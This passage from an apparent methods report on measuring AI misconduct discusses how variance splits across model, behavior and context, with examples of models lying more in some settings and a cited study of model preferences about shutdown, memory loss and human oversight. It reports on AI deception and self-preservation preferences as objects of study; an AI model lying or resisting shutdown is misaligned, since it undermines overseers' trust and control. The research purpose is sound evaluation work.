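| Model by behavior | One model lies more in every setting but accepts shutdown | Several general factors |
| Model by context | One model behaves worse in every way when coding | Contexts that select broad personas |
| Model by behavior by context | One model lies more only when coding | Narrow if-then links specific to each model |

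Because a single factor can also produce interactions, researchers would still need to check for a common shape that grows or shrinks with the model's average. They should also compare odds instead of percentages, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, because when a model almost never misbehaves, its percentage has little room to fall.

No one appears to have run this experiment on bad conduct. The factor analyses compared models across behaviors but averaged over contexts, and Järviniemi and colleagues tested a different kind of misconduct in each setting. In Yost and colleagues' analysis of their police personas' responses, the scenario explained about 39 percent of the variance and the persona about 4 percent. The remaining variance combined the interaction between persona and scenario with noise.

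The closest design is a study of preferences, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026). It asked eight models about 15 outcomes that could affect them, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, using five question formats and repeating everything five times. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

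A model's distinctive likes and dislikes depended heavily on how Hung asked about them. Preferences that were specific to a model and held across formats accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance, compared with 18.6 percent for preferences specific to a model in a particular format. Attitudes toward human oversight, however, carried over well across formats.

If bad conduct followed the same pattern, narrow links would matter more than broad personas. But Hung standardized the scores within each model and format, which removed any general difference between models and any tendency of a model to score higher in one format across all outcomes. The analysis therefore could not have detected a general factor or a broad persona tied to a format. A study of misconduct would have to keep both kinds of difference in its scores.

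Hung's results also suggest that, when the number of test runs is limited, adding formats improves reliability more than adding repeats. With five formats and five repeats, the reliability of a model's preference profile was .35. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to .38, while doubling the formats would raise it to .52.
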